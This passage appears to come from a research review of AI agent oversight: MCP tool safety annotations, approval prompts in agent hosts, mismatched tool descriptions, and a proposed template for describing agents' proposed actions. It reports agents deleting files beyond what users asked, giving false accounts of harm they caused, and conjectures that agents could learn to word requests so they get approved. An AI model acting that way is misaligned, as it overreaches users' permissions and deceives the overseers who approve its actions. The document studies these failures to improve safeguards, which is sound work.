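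The evidence so far suggests that mandates get documents published, at least when a fine is possible. It gives much less reason to expect candour from the largest companies. More precise questions may help, but the EU template already includes a question about which websites a company crawled, and the lab's August review found no provider that had answered it. The AI Office would have to reject some of these summaries to show that a vague answer has consequences. In October, Uuk (2026) reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* criticism that the Commission was enforcing the Act too slowly and with too few resources.

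## How well are the standard labels on AI agents' tools filled in?

Model cards and training summaries describe a model or its data. An AI agent also depends on tools, such as one that sends email or deletes files. Tool developers fill in a much shorter form, with four yes/no questions about what the tool can do. A wrong answer can do harm more directly than a gap in a model card, because some programs use the answers to decide whether to ask a person before the agent acts.

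### How an agent calls a tool

The questions belong to the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used open standard for connecting AI agents to outside tools. The user works in an application called the host, such as a coding assistant. A separate program, called the server, provides one or more tools. A call has four steps:

1. The host requests a list of the server's tools. For each tool, the server sends a name, the inputs it needs and usually a description in ordinary language. It can also send annotations, which are optional fields that include the four yes/no answers.
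2. A language model reads this list along with the user's request. It picks a tool and fills in the inputs, such as the name of a file to delete.
3. The host either passes the call to the server immediately or first shows the user an approval request.
4. The server runs the tool and returns the result, which the model reads before deciding what to do next.

The model does not see the tool's code when it chooses, so it has to rely on what the tool's author wrote. According to *Tools* (2026), part of the current Model Context Protocol specification, a person "SHOULD" always be able to refuse a call. In technical standards, "should" marks a recommendation, not a requirement, so the specification does not force a host to ask the person first.

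### The four questions and their cautious defaults

*Tool Annotations as Risk Vocabulary* (Hungerford, Morrow and Chang, 2026), a March post on the Model Context Protocol blog, explains the four annotations and suggests how a host could use each one.

| Annotation | Question | Answer assumed if blank | Possible use by a host |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only | Does the tool leave everything as it was? | No | If yes, skip the approval request |
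| Destructive | If the tool changes things, can it do more than add to them? | Yes | If yes, show a warning first |
| Idempotent | Is it safe to repeat a call with the same inputs? | No | If yes, try again after a failure |
| Open-world | Does the tool deal with anything outside a closed system, such as the web? | Yes | If yes, check the output for malicious text |

The destructive field matters only for tools that are not read-only, since a tool that changes nothing cannot destroy anything.

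The defaults are deliberately cautious. If an author leaves all four fields blank, a host should assume that the tool can change things, destroy data, do damage if repeated and reach the outside world. There is no similar agreement about what a blank section in a model card means.

The labels are still only hints, because an author can label a tool read-only and write code that deletes files. The specification therefore requires hosts to treat labels as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, asked during the original review how a host could use a flag it could not trust. The compromise was to let each host decide how much weight to give the labels. A company that runs its own servers has good reason to believe their labels, but someone who installs a stranger's server has much less. In practice, according to Hungerford and colleagues,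 most hosts treat a server as trusted once someone has decided to install it.

Even a truthful label describes only one tool. A tool that searches email is fairly harmless on its own, but an attacker may be able to misuse it if the same agent can also read web pages and send messages to strangers.

### What hosts do with the answers

Hungerford and colleagues reported in March that hosts mostly used annotations to decide whether to ask for confirmation. No host showed the annotations in the approval request, and none let users filter tools by them. The closest thing they found was GitHub's read-only mode, which about 17% of users had turned on.

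The best evidence on whether this has changed comes from November. In *When Neither Side Confirms*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) examined the code of 41 popular open-source hosts (25 applications and 16 software kits for building agents). The table shows what each host does by default when an agent calls an ordinary MCP tool.

| Default behaviour | Hosts |
|---|---|
| No approval step | 32 |
| Shows an approval request, with a few exceptions | 7 |
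| Decides from the annotations (Codex CLI) | 1 |
| Lets a language model decide (Qwen Code) | 1 |

One of the seven, Microsoft's VS Code, skips the approval request for tools labelled read-only. In 39 of the 41 hosts, labelling a tool destructive made no difference. Seven of the 16 kits have a dedicated approval option, but developers have to turn it on. Whether an agent asks for approval first depends largely on who built it, as the AI Agent Index also found for whole products.

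Yao and colleagues checked whether a request appears but not what it contains, so their study does not show whether any host has begun to display annotations to the user. No other source appears to report that one has. The July 2026 specification kept annotations optional and untrusted. It also introduced a new way for a server to ask the user something during a call, and a Model Context Protocol (2026) post gives confirmation as an example. Proposals for additional annotations were still drafts in April, according to the Model Context Protocol group discussing them.

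Server authors and host makers often rely on each other to ask the user for confirmation. One server, which works with the mapping program QGIS, skips its own confirmation by default because, according to its instructions, hosts already control destructive calls. Yet 16 of the 25 applications have no approval step. Yao and colleagues also describe a database server whose tool for deleting a whole database asks the user to confirm, but goes ahead without an answer if the host cannot display the question.

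The 41 hosts are all open source, and closed products may have stronger safeguards. Yao and colleagues paired each destructive tool in their sample with each of the 25 applications, and in 60.7% of the pairs the tool would run without approval. Adding seven closed applications, including Claude Code and Cursor, reduced this to 47.5%, but they relied on documentation for how those seven behave, which is weaker evidence than code.

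### One deletion tool with three different labels

Suppose a tool named "delete_file" permanently deletes a file on the user's computer. A careful author labels it as not read-only, destructive, idempotent (deleting the same file twice has no further effect) and closed-world. Another author writes the same tool but leaves every field blank. A third copies the labels from a tool that lists files, and so marks the deletion tool as read-only and not destructive.

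The next table shows what happens in this invented example under the default settings that Yao and colleagues found, assuming that the server does not ask for confirmation itself.

| Host | Correct labels | Blank labels | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini CLI, Zed | Approval request | Approval request | Approval request |
| VS Code, Codex CLI | Approval request | Approval request | Nothing; the file is deleted |
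| Cline, Goose | Nothing; the file is deleted | Nothing; the file is deleted | Nothing; the file is deleted |

Correct labels and blank ones give the same result in every host, because an unlabelled tool counts as destructive by default. Only reassuring labels change what the user sees, and here those labels are false. If the host shows a request, the user may see the tool's name and the file it is about to delete. Unless hosts have changed since March, the user will not see whether the tool's author labelled it destructive, labelled it safe or left the label blank.

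Yao and colleagues ran a similar test with a tool that deletes a note from a list. The only warning that it does this was an annotation. They told each agent to delete a note titled "old draft". The coding agent opencode and four software kits deleted it without asking. The coding agents Codex CLI and Crush showed an approval request, and cancelling it kept the note.

### How many tools have labels

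The largest count is in Trofimov and Novikov's *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (2026). On 27 July 2026, they tried to contact all 9,234 servers in MCP's official registry that had an online address. A little over half (4,838) returned a list of tools, 98,291 in total. The researchers recorded the tools' labels without calling any of the tools.

Of the tools, 74.0% had at least one of the four fields set, and 61.7% had all four. These rates are high partly because a single publisher, Pipeworx, supplied 45.0% of the tools, all of which had all four fields set. The table shows how much this affects the totals.

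| Share of tools with | All tools | Without Pipeworx |
|---|---|---|
| At least one field set | 74.0% | 52.8% |
| All four fields set | 61.7% | 30.3% |
| No annotation | 26.0% | 47.2% |
| The most common combination: read-only, not destructive, idempotent, open-world | 39.9% | 7.3% |

These figures imply that about 80% of Pipeworx's tools have the same four answers. The answers may well be right, because many tools only look up information on the internet. But when a template fills in thousands of labels at once, those labels are weak evidence of how often authors think about the questions. Automatically generated model cards raise the same problem.

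The destructive field was set on 65.8% of tools, but most of those were labelled read-only, which makes the field meaningless. Only 12.9% of all tools had an answer that applied, and 3.1% were labelled destructive. Removing Pipeworx changes the last two figures only slightly, to 11.7% and 3.2%.

In *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, Afsar (2026) set out to learn what a typical published server is like. In August, Afsar randomly chose 400 servers that users install on their own computers and tried to start each one once, without repairing any or supplying passwords. Only 195 ran, and 58.8% of their 2,766 tools had no annotation.

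An earlier sample of 24 hand-picked servers, of which 16 ran, gave a lower figure of 41.5%. Afsar attributes the difference to the many reference servers in that sample, which developers use as models and which tend to have labels. The AI Transparency Atlas may have had the same problem with its 100 model cards.

In the random sample, 72 servers had labels on every tool and 122 had none on any tool. (One server had no tools.) Authors who start labelling therefore seem to finish, unlike the makers of model cards, who often fill in the training section and skip limitations. This may be partly because answering four yes/no questions takes much less work than describing a model's weaknesses. Software or shared code may also add the labels to all of a server's tools at once.

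In the census, 26.0% of tools were unlabelled, compared with 58.8% in the random sample. Most of this gap comes from Pipeworx, and without it the census figure rises to 47.2%. The studies also cover different kinds of server. Trofimov and Novikov contacted servers that run online, while Afsar studied servers that run on the user's computer. Companies may be more likely to offer online servers and to label them properly, although neither study tested this. Afsar also had to leave out 53 servers that needed passwords or other credentials.

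Chance could account for some of the remaining gap. The servers in Afsar's sample labelled either all their tools or none, so the sample is closer to 194 independent observations than to 2,766. The largest server had 300 tools, and if its author had made the opposite choice, the share of tools with labels would have changed by almost 11 percentage points.

*Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026), a smaller study, found an even larger share of tools without labels. Only 325 of its 1,856 tools had annotations, so 82.5% had none. The share of unlabelled tools therefore depends heavily on which servers researchers include, but outside Pipeworx it is roughly half or more in all of the larger samples.

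### Which tools lack the warning

Missing labels matter because many unlabelled tools can do harm. Yao and colleagues used language models to assess all 1,519 tools in 40 randomly chosen code repositories, and the models classed 319 (21%) as destructive. In the census, only 3.1% of tools were labelled destructive. The two figures are not directly comparable, because Yao and colleagues also counted tools that send messages, move money or run any command they receive. People who checked a sample of the models' judgements also thought that some of the actions were reversible.

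Their main estimate avoids this comparison because it covers only destructive tools. About 70% of these had neither a destructive label nor a confirmation step in the server. The 95% interval is wide, 43% to 88%, mainly because the search software missed most destructive tools and the researchers had to estimate the rest from the 40 repositories. Another 20% of destructive tools had the label but no confirmation step.

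A blank label is harmless if the host follows the cautious defaults. Yao and colleagues calculated that if every host asked the user unless a tool was labelled read-only or not destructive, the share of pairs in which a destructive tool runs without approval would fall from 60.7% to 5.4% for the 25 applications. In the remaining 5.4%, the destructive tools are wrongly labelled read-only or not destructive. The figure is at least 10.6% across all 41 hosts when the destructive tools that the search software missed are included.

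These estimates, the best available, suggest that about one in 20 to one in 10 destructive tools has a reassuring label and no confirmation of its own. Some of those labels may be correct by MCP's definition, which contrasts destructive changes with additions. An author could reasonably label a tool that sends email "not destructive", because it only adds a message to someone's inbox. But the sender cannot take the message back, and none of the four questions covers whether the user can undo an action.

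Following the defaults would also produce many more requests. Among tools that the search software wrongly flagged as destructive, the share of pairs in which the user gets a request would rise from 32.5% to 82.6%. People who get too many requests may stop reading them.

### Do cautious defaults reward reassuring answers?

The defaults may give authors a reason to describe their tools as safer than they are. This is an inference from how the form works. No study appears to have tested why authors choose their answers.

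Marking a tool as destructive has the same effect as leaving the field blank, while marking it as read-only may spare users an interruption. Hungerford and colleagues advise tool authors to answer "yes" to read-only for tools that change nothing, "no" to destructive for tools that only add things, and "no" to open-world for tools that stay within a closed system. All three answers are reassuring, because only reassuring answers differ from the defaults.

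That design makes sense if authors are honest, because it gives the makers of safe tools a reason to label them. But a careless or dishonest author can get the same benefit from false labels, and MCP has no built-in check on whether the labels are true.

The census fits this explanation but does not prove it. Among tools with a meaningful answer to the destructive question, the answer was "no" for about three-quarters. Many of these tools probably do only add things, and Trofimov and Novikov draw no conclusions about what authors intended. Most authors would also gain little by lying at present, because only two of the 41 hosts, VS Code and Codex CLI, are known to skip requests because of a reassuring label.

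The temptation would grow if more hosts relied on the labels. The estimate that only 5.4% of pairs would then lack approval assumes that tool authors would keep their present answers, but some might switch to "yes" for read-only if that removed approval requests everywhere. Yao and colleagues suggest that hosts could skip requests only for tools labelled read-only. Hosts would then ask for approval for tools wrongly labelled "not destructive", but still not for tools wrongly labelled read-only.

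Checking the answers would help more. OpenAI requires developers who submit apps for ChatGPT to answer three of the four questions (all but idempotent) for every tool and to justify their answers. In its guidelines, OpenAI calls incorrect or missing labels a common cause of rejection. According to a rejection notice quoted in a developer's post on the company's forum, *Clarification needed on rejection feedback* (2026), some of the labels "do not appear to match the tool's behavior".

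These rules should push the fill rate for those three questions close to 100%. They also make a wrong answer risky for the developer. Early filings under the EU and California laws suggest that a vague answer rarely carries such a risk. Yes/no questions make the rules easier to enforce, because a reviewer can run a tool to see whether it deletes something. OpenAI does not appear to have published how many wrong labels its reviewers catch or miss.

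### Do the descriptions match the code?

The four answers cover very little, so a model choosing a tool depends mostly on the written description. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared descriptions with code for tools from 2,214 servers written in Python. Of 19,200 tools, 11.3% had no description. Of the 17,030 that the researchers could check, 1,907 (11.2%) had a description that did not match the code. Mismatched descriptions appeared on 35% of the servers.

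About three-quarters of the mismatches concerned what the tool was for, and the rest were side effects that the description left out. In the most common type, at 35.4%, the description included something the code did not do. The table gives four real cases.

| What the description promises | What the code does |
|---|---|
| Submits an order to a financial exchange after the user approves it | Submits the order without asking |
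| Converts a PDF to text on the user's own computer | Uploads the PDF to an outside service |
| Repeats a message | Repeats the message and adds a secret key |
| Gives local weather forecasts | Looks up exchange rates |

The exchange tool is the most worrying of these for anyone who relies on approval requests. Its description implies that there will be a chance to stop the order, so a model or a person who read it might let the call through.

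A language model did the comparison, judging each tool once for agreement and once for disagreement, then resolving any conflict between the two answers. Shi and colleagues checked by hand 200 tools that the model had flagged and 200 that it had passed. They found that it had wrongly flagged eight tools and missed five mismatches, and they report that the method catches 97.5% of mismatches.

That figure is too high for the full set of tools, because the model passed far more tools than it flagged. If it missed 2.5% of the 15,123 it passed, as in the hand check, it overlooked almost 380 mismatches and caught only about 83% of them all. Adding the missed mismatches and removing the tools it wrongly flagged would raise the share of mismatched descriptions from 11.2% to about 13%. This correction is rough because it is based on only five missed cases.

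Shi and colleagues did not check the yes/no labels. A mismatch between a tool's description and its code does not show that the author meant to deceive. The author may have planned a feature and never built it, or changed the code and forgotten to update the description.

### Vague descriptions and old ones

A description can also be too vague to be wrong. Shi and colleagues give the real example of a tool described as "Process some data", which only puts a number and a name into a fixed sentence. In *From Docs to Descriptions*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) searched 10,831 servers for faults like this. They counted 3,572 confusing accounts of what a tool does, 1,137 cases of unclear limits and 773 of unmentioned side effects. If each confusing account came from a different server, a third of the servers would have one. The counts are rough because GPT-4o mini, a small, older language model,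 identified the problems.

Clear tool descriptions that give any warning seem to be rare. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* classifies 65.2% of the descriptions in its sample as stating only the tool's basic function and 7.0% as including security information.

Tool authors have a reason to explain what their tools are for. In an experiment by Wang and colleagues, a language model chose between servers that did the same job but had different descriptions. It picked the one that met the researchers' standards 72% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. Describing the tool's function clearly made the most difference, followed by accuracy. Completeness, which includes side effects, mattered less, so authors gain more from describing what a tool can do than from disclosing what else it might do. Overstating a tool's abilities may also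 attract a model that cannot see the code. That would fit Shi and colleagues' finding that overclaiming is the most common mismatch, but neither study tested authors' motives.

Descriptions could become wrong if authors don't keep them up to date. *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (Bharti, 2026) followed the official registry for almost 89 days from the end of April 2026. About 75% of the entries never changed. Over 30 days, 11.9% of entries changed in some respect, such as a new version number, but only 3.3% changed their description. Over 89 days, the figures were about 19% and 7%. The 89-day figures are less certain because they come from the registry's early months, when it was smaller.

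These figures are only indirect evidence about tools. Bharti studied the registry's own summary of each server, and the registry holds no information about individual tools, as *Same Name, Different Server* (2026) confirmed by collecting all 72,606 of the registry's version records. An unchanged summary is also not necessarily out of date, because the server may not have changed, and a summary of at most 100 characters may stay accurate through many updates.

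No study appears to have followed the tools' own descriptions and yes/no labels over time, so nobody knows how many of those that don't match what the tool does were once accurate. This matters most to users who choose "always allow" for a tool after one approval. They rely on the tool to keep behaving as it did that day, but its author can change the code without changing the description or the labels.

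## What should we expect of a fixed template for an agent's proposed actions?

An approval request today often contains little more than a tool's name and inputs, or a command the agent proposes to run. An action template would give every request the same fields, much as the 2018 proposals did for models and datasets. Five fields would cover most of what a person needs to decide.

| Field | Question |
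|---|---|
| Action | What will the agent do, and with which tool or command? |
| Target | Which files, people, accounts or systems will it act on, and how many? |
| Effects | What will be different afterwards, and for whom? |
| Risks | What could go wrong, and how serious would it be? |
| Reversibility | Who can undo the action, and until when? |

Reversibility is hard to describe because an action can be reversible in one sense and not in another. *AURA-Eval* (2026), a framework for testing how agents act under risk, divides it into a technical question, whether anyone can restore the data, and a practical one, whether anyone can undo the consequences. A company can delete a mistaken announcement from its website within a minute, but some people will already have read it.

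Some software already keeps a similar record. *AgentTrust* (2026), which checks agents' actions before they run, records the type of action, the tool, a plain-language description, the inputs and the exact command. A separate evaluator then adds a risk level, from "none" to "critical", and an explanation. But no widely used agent appears to fill in all five fields, so the evidence has to come from older forms and experiments on other kinds of approval request.

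### Two truthful descriptions of one deletion

Suppose a manager asks an agent to tidy a folder shared with five colleagues. The agent finds 212 files that nobody has opened for a year and proposes deleting them. Of these, 203 are exact duplicates of files that will stay, and the other nine are the only copies of signed supplier contracts. The colleagues uploaded 31 of the 212 files. The storage service keeps deleted files in a bin for 30 days and then erases them.

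The agent could fill in the template for this invented case in at least two ways.

| Field | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Delete files that nobody has opened for a year | Delete files for all six people who share the folder |
| Target | 212 old files, more than 95% of them duplicates | 212 files, including the only copies of nine signed contracts |
| Effects | Frees 3 GB and makes current files easier to find | Removes 31 files that colleagues uploaded |
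| Risks | Someone may want an old file later | The team may be unable to prove what a supplier agreed to |
| Reversibility | Anyone in the team can restore the files for 30 days | Nobody can restore the files after 30 days |

Both versions have a fill rate of 100%, and every entry is true. But most managers would probably approve the first request and either refuse the second or ask the agent to keep the contracts. The first version is less candid because it omits the nine contracts, the fact most likely to change the decision. The second omits the duplicates, so the manager might reject a clean-up that is mostly useful.

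Stricter questions would leave the agent less room to choose what to write. If the target field had to list every file with no other copy, both versions would name the nine contracts, and software could find them by comparing the files. But the template's designer would have to think of that question in advance, and the question wouldn't help with an email or a payment.

Neither version addresses whether "tidy" meant "delete". Agents have misread such instructions before. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a case, adapted from the company's incident log, in which a user asked its coding agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work on a software project). The agent tried to delete branches on the shared server, although the user may have meant only those on their own computer. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed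 290 public reports of agents misusing files and found some in which the agent deleted files that the user had asked it to archive or rename. Quoting the user's original instruction above the request's five fields would make such mismatches easier to notice.

### How far the record of model cards applies

An action template has the same basic weakness as a model card, because whoever proposes the action may also describe it. The two forms are otherwise very different.

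| | Model card | Action template |
|---|---|---|
| Who fills it in | The model's maker, sometimes with a drafting tool | The agent, or the software that runs it |
| Cost | About 40 minutes for a detailed card | Seconds of computing |
| Frequency | Usually once per model | Up to hundreds of times a day |
| Checking the entries | Often requires new tests of the model | Software can check many entries before the action or just after it |
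| Reader | Anyone, or nobody | A particular person, who must answer before the agent goes on |
| Cost of an honest entry | Possible loss of users, or legal trouble | Possible refusal, which leaves the task unfinished |

Three of these differences make the record of model cards a weaker guide here. Lack of time probably explains many blank cards, but a language model can fill in five fields in very little time. Many entries, such as the number of files, are computed and need no judgement. Software can also catch a false entry within seconds by comparing the request with what the agent did, while a wrong number on a model card may go uncorrected for years.

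Computing the effects can be difficult, though. Zhong and colleagues give the example of "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but runs whatever code the file contains, so nobody can work out its effects from the command alone.

A tool's description is not a reliable source either. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), a language model labelled the consequences of 100 tools from their names, descriptions and inputs. It gave the same main action as human labellers for 90% of the tools, but exactly the same set of actions for only 69%. Yan deliberately included many ambiguous tools, so the model would probably do better on a typical set.

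Another approach is to run the command first and make its effects permanent later. Zhong and colleagues built a file system that holds an agent's changes in a separate area until the user accepts them, so a request for approval can list the files that actually changed. They tested it on 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects. In eight, the agent detected the damage and undid it. In the other three, the agent treated the changes as part of the task, but the user could still reject them. This works for files, but it can't reverse actions such as sending an email or reading a password.

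An agent's own account of its actions is much less dependable. Among the reports Zhong and colleagues studied that recorded the agent's reaction to the harm, the agent carried on as if nothing had happened in 68%, acknowledged the damage in 21% and gave a false account in 11%. People are more likely to report an agent that missed its mistake than one that caught it, so these figures would overstate how often agents in general fail to acknowledge harm. They still show that an agent may be unable to fill in the effects field correctly because it doesn't know what it did.

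The last row of the table makes the comparison with model cards stronger. An agent has no sales to lose, but it can't complete its task if the action it proposes is refused. If its developer trains it to complete tasks, it could learn to describe actions in whatever way gets them approved, even if nobody intended that. This is a conjecture, but such training would favour the first description of the 212 files over the second.

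### Five predictions

The predictions in the next table are this reference's own inferences from the record of model cards, datasheets and tool annotations. Nobody appears to have tested them on a five-field template. The confidence levels are rough judgements, not calculations.

| Prediction | Confidence | Observation that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Where software requires the template, nearly every approval request will have one | 95% | More than 5% of requests in such a product lack the template |
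| The action and target fields will be complete and almost always correct | 85% | A comparison with the agent's logs finds more than 5% of these entries missing or wrong |
| Most risk entries will be generic | 70% | Readers who see only the risk entry can usually pick out its action from five actions of the same type |
| A few stock answers will dominate the risk and reversibility fields | 75% | The ten most common answers to each question cover less than half of a large, varied set of requests |
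| Readers will pay less attention as requests accumulate | 90% | People catch as many planted faults after a month of use as on the first day |

The safest prediction is that agents' requests for approval will include the template. Almost all of the most popular models on Hugging Face have a card even though the site doesn't require one, and software can refuse to send a request without a template. But agents take many actions without requesting approval. *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (Majeed, Mahmoud and Nadi, 2026) used a language model to classify 1,723 applications on GitHub that connect to MCP tools. Only 37.2% had a step that stops the agent until the user approves, while 90.8% kept logs. A log can help someone find out what happened to the nine contracts, but not in time to save them.

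Commercial agents don't always ask for permission either. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, tested five in May and June 2026. They found that users mostly had to choose between frequent permission requests and an automatic reviewer users could barely see or control. With a tool set to "Needs approval", the Claude chatbot once created an email draft without asking. ChatGPT's agent mode, which works through a remote browser, gave users no way to set permissions. These products change quickly, so some of this may no longer be true.

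The action and target fields will probably be complete, because software already has the information. The fields that identify a model in AI bills of materials are nearly always complete for the same reason. The prediction about action and target fields assumes that the software copies the entries from the actual call. If it copied them from the tool's description, many would be wrong, because about one description in nine doesn't match the tool's code.

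Generic risk entries are the least certain of the five. So far, most model cards that mention risks copy their text from other cards, and language models that draft cards tend to write placeholders about ethics. An agent is better placed to be specific because it has just looked through the folder. It could easily name the contracts that would be lost, provided it checked whether other copies existed. If it didn't check, it can only write that someone may want an old file later, which is true of almost any deletion.

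Stock answers are common even when a form gives people good reason to think. Yan asked 35 people to set their own rules for an agent in four areas: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information. For each area they could choose "allow", "ask" or "never". They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules (81.4%), and 16 people chose it for all four. "Ask" is a sensible answer for someone who wants to judge each case, and with only three options one was bound to be common, so the result is only loosely comparable with written entries. Tool annotations are a closer match, and a large part of the registry uses a single publisher's standard set of answers.

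Repeated entries in a template can be correct. If a storage service keeps every deleted file for 30 days, every deletion request should have the same reversibility entry. The danger is that readers stop looking at that field and miss the one request in a hundred that is different.

### Does a fuller request lead to better decisions?

In the most relevant experiment, from November 2026, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*) asked 80 unpaid volunteers to review an agent's requests. Each person made 12 decisions, for a total of 960. Half of the requests were harmless, and the other half would have broken a restriction the user had set at the start.

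In the researchers' main example, the user allows the agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. Several steps later, the agent copies raw invoice rows into a file, then asks to send that file to the auditor. The user has approved both the tool and the recipient, so nothing in the request itself looks wrong.

Twenty people used each of four versions of the request. The first had a short description of the action, and the second added the exact inputs. The third also included the user's original instruction and a full log of the agent's actions. The fourth arranged the same facts as the third around a single statement of the consequences, for example that the file came from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor.

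| Version | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Correct answers about the request | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57.1% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 67.9% | 23.4 seconds |
| Full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 76.7% | 38.6 seconds |
| Statement of consequences | 24.2% | 85.8% | 81.7% | 33.2 seconds |

Unsafe approvals fell at every step, and most of the fall came from adding information. The effect of moving from the full log to the statement of consequences is less certain. After allowing for differences between people and scenarios, Hossain and colleagues estimate that it reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points, but the 95% interval runs from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8, so it includes no effect. The study was also small, and the researchers had not registered their analysis in advance.

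Between the first version and the last, approvals of unsafe requests fell by about 31 points and approvals of harmless ones by about 6, so people weren't simply refusing everything. But half of the requests in the study were unsafe, and the share would be far lower in ordinary use. If 10 requests in 1,000 were unsafe and people approved requests at the same rates as they did with the statement of consequences, they would stop about eight unsafe requests and refuse about 140 harmless ones. Many would probably start approving more after so many pointless refusals.

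The fuller versions also took longer to review. At the median times in the table, 100 requests with a short description would take about 27 minutes, and 100 with a statement of consequences about 55 minutes.

Even with the best version, people approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests. It made no difference for violations that depended on several earlier steps, where people approved seven of 30 unsafe requests with the log and the same number with the statement. A single sentence may be too short to explain how a file passed through several stages.

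These results support a good effects field more than the whole template. The exact details correspond roughly to the action and target fields, and the statement of consequences to the effects field, but no version had a separate field for risks or reversibility. The statements of consequences came from a monitoring program that tracks where data came from and never reads the agent's own account. In the shared folder example, a similar program would report the nine contracts instead of leaving the agent to decide whether to mention them. Nobody in the study had to judge a description that an agent had written to get its action approved.

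In a test without human reviewers, the monitor normally caught 69 of 80 violations that depended on earlier steps. When the researchers stopped it from comparing actions with the user's instruction, so that it could only look for sensitive actions in general, it caught 30, and its false alarms rose from 5 to 15 in 120 harmless cases. A risk field that warns about deletion in general would probably fail in the same way, flagging harmless clean-ups and missing deletions that break the user's rule.

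### What happens after many requests

The volunteers saw 12 requests in about 20 minutes. Developers who use coding agents may see dozens or hundreds in a day, and the evidence suggests they cope poorly.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the largest experiment. A research company recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests.

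This fits the prediction of declining attention well, but the experiment has weaknesses. The testers were not risking their own files, so they had less reason to be careful than a developer at work. People who click quickly also reach 50 requests sooner, so careless testers may be more common late in a session, which could explain some of the decline. Anthropic published the result to justify replacing most requests with an automatic reviewer, which blocked 89% of the same commands. Still, the overall catch rate is so low that these weaknesses probably don't fully explain it.

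In real use of Claude Code, people grant 97% of approval requests, which doesn't necessarily show carelessness, because most commands are safe. The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents before starting work. The two rates aren't directly comparable, because a plan covers a whole task and gives people more to disagree with, but they suggest that people will push back when a request is infrequent and concerns a choice they care about. A template attached to one plan for the shared folder might get more attention than the same template attached to 212 separate deletions.

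Surveys of developers suggest the same. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 people who use AI agents and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of those 107, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved by default. When asked about changes over time, 33.6% said they had become less careful, and the true share may well be higher, since people may not notice or admit it.

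Readers also look at some parts of a request more than others. In the same survey, 31.8% said they check the named file and 25.2% said they focus on the command or title. Such readers could make up their minds from the action and target fields before they reach the risks. The most harmful part of the agent's first description of the 212 files would then be the second line, where the agent wrote "more than 95% of them duplicates" instead of mentioning the contracts.

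People are more cautious about deletion. More than three-quarters said they check requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more closely, and 69.2% were less likely to let an agent delete files than to grant other requests. One interviewee said an agent had asked to delete the computer's entire C drive. Salerno and colleagues recommend making reversibility clearer and letting people say whether they are refusing one action or the whole approach. Both changes would help the manager with the shared folder, because the best answer there is to delete the duplicates and keep the contracts.

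Developers who review their agents' code carefully aren't necessarily careful about approving their agents' actions. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers and found that 64% often approved at least one type of action without close review. The share was 61% among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote. Knowing about the dangers didn't seem to help either. Of the developers who had heard of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of the others. Heavy users may both hear about more incidents and approve more requests, but the gap remained after the researchers allowed for how often and how long people had used agents.

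Developers who inspected diffs, which show what changed in a file, were less likely to approve four of the seven types of action without careful review, including destructive commands and access to secrets. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check. Alternatively, cautious developers may be more likely both to inspect diffs and to review actions carefully. If having something concrete to check is what helps, a list of the files with no other copy would help the manager more than a paragraph about risk.

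Many people eventually stop reading approval requests. Of the 290 reports that Zhong and colleagues studied, 80 involved a user who had let the agent act without asking, and 31 involved a request that was too uninformative to judge. Some reports involved both. People choose which incidents to publish, so these counts don't measure how common each problem is. A better template could have helped directly with the 31 uninformative requests, but not with agents that never asked. It might help indirectly with those if clearer and less frequent requests persuaded more people to leave approval switched on.

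Attention may also move elsewhere instead of disappearing. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports an Anthropic study of millions of interactions, in which experienced users approved actions automatically more often but also interrupted the agent more often when something looked unusual. This qualifies the prediction but doesn't refute it, because interrupting works for a long programming task that is going wrong but comes too late for a message the agent has already sent.

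### Can people decide in advance?

People who tire of reading an agent's requests could set rules beforehand, so that it asks less often. Yan tested this with 113 people who didn't work in the software industry. They supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved or refused every action. For another, a language model let some actions through and referred the rest to the person. The third group, of 35 people, set their own rules.

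People who set their own rules saw fewer requests than those who decided on every action (an average of 10.9, compared with 18), but they blocked about 40% of the actions that went too far, compared with 59.6%. The adjusted difference was 20.1 percentage points (95% interval 8.1 to 32.1). Of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead in the group with rules, people had personally approved 133 after their own "ask" rule sent them the request, so most of the failures didn't come from careless rules.

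One of the seven actions closely resembles the shared folder. The agent proposed permanently deleting an old work timesheet, which nobody had asked it to do. All the groups saw the same plain description. Among the people who decided on every action, 12 of 34 approved the deletion. Among those who had set their own rules and saw the request, 17 of 29 did. Yan doesn't establish why the second group approved more. Having set a rule may have made them feel protected, or the groups may have differed from the start, because Yan recruited some extra people for the rules group alone. The request described the deletion clearly and truthfully, so a well-filled reversibility field would not have told people anything new, yet over a third of even the more cautious group approved it.

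### Should the agent write the description at all?

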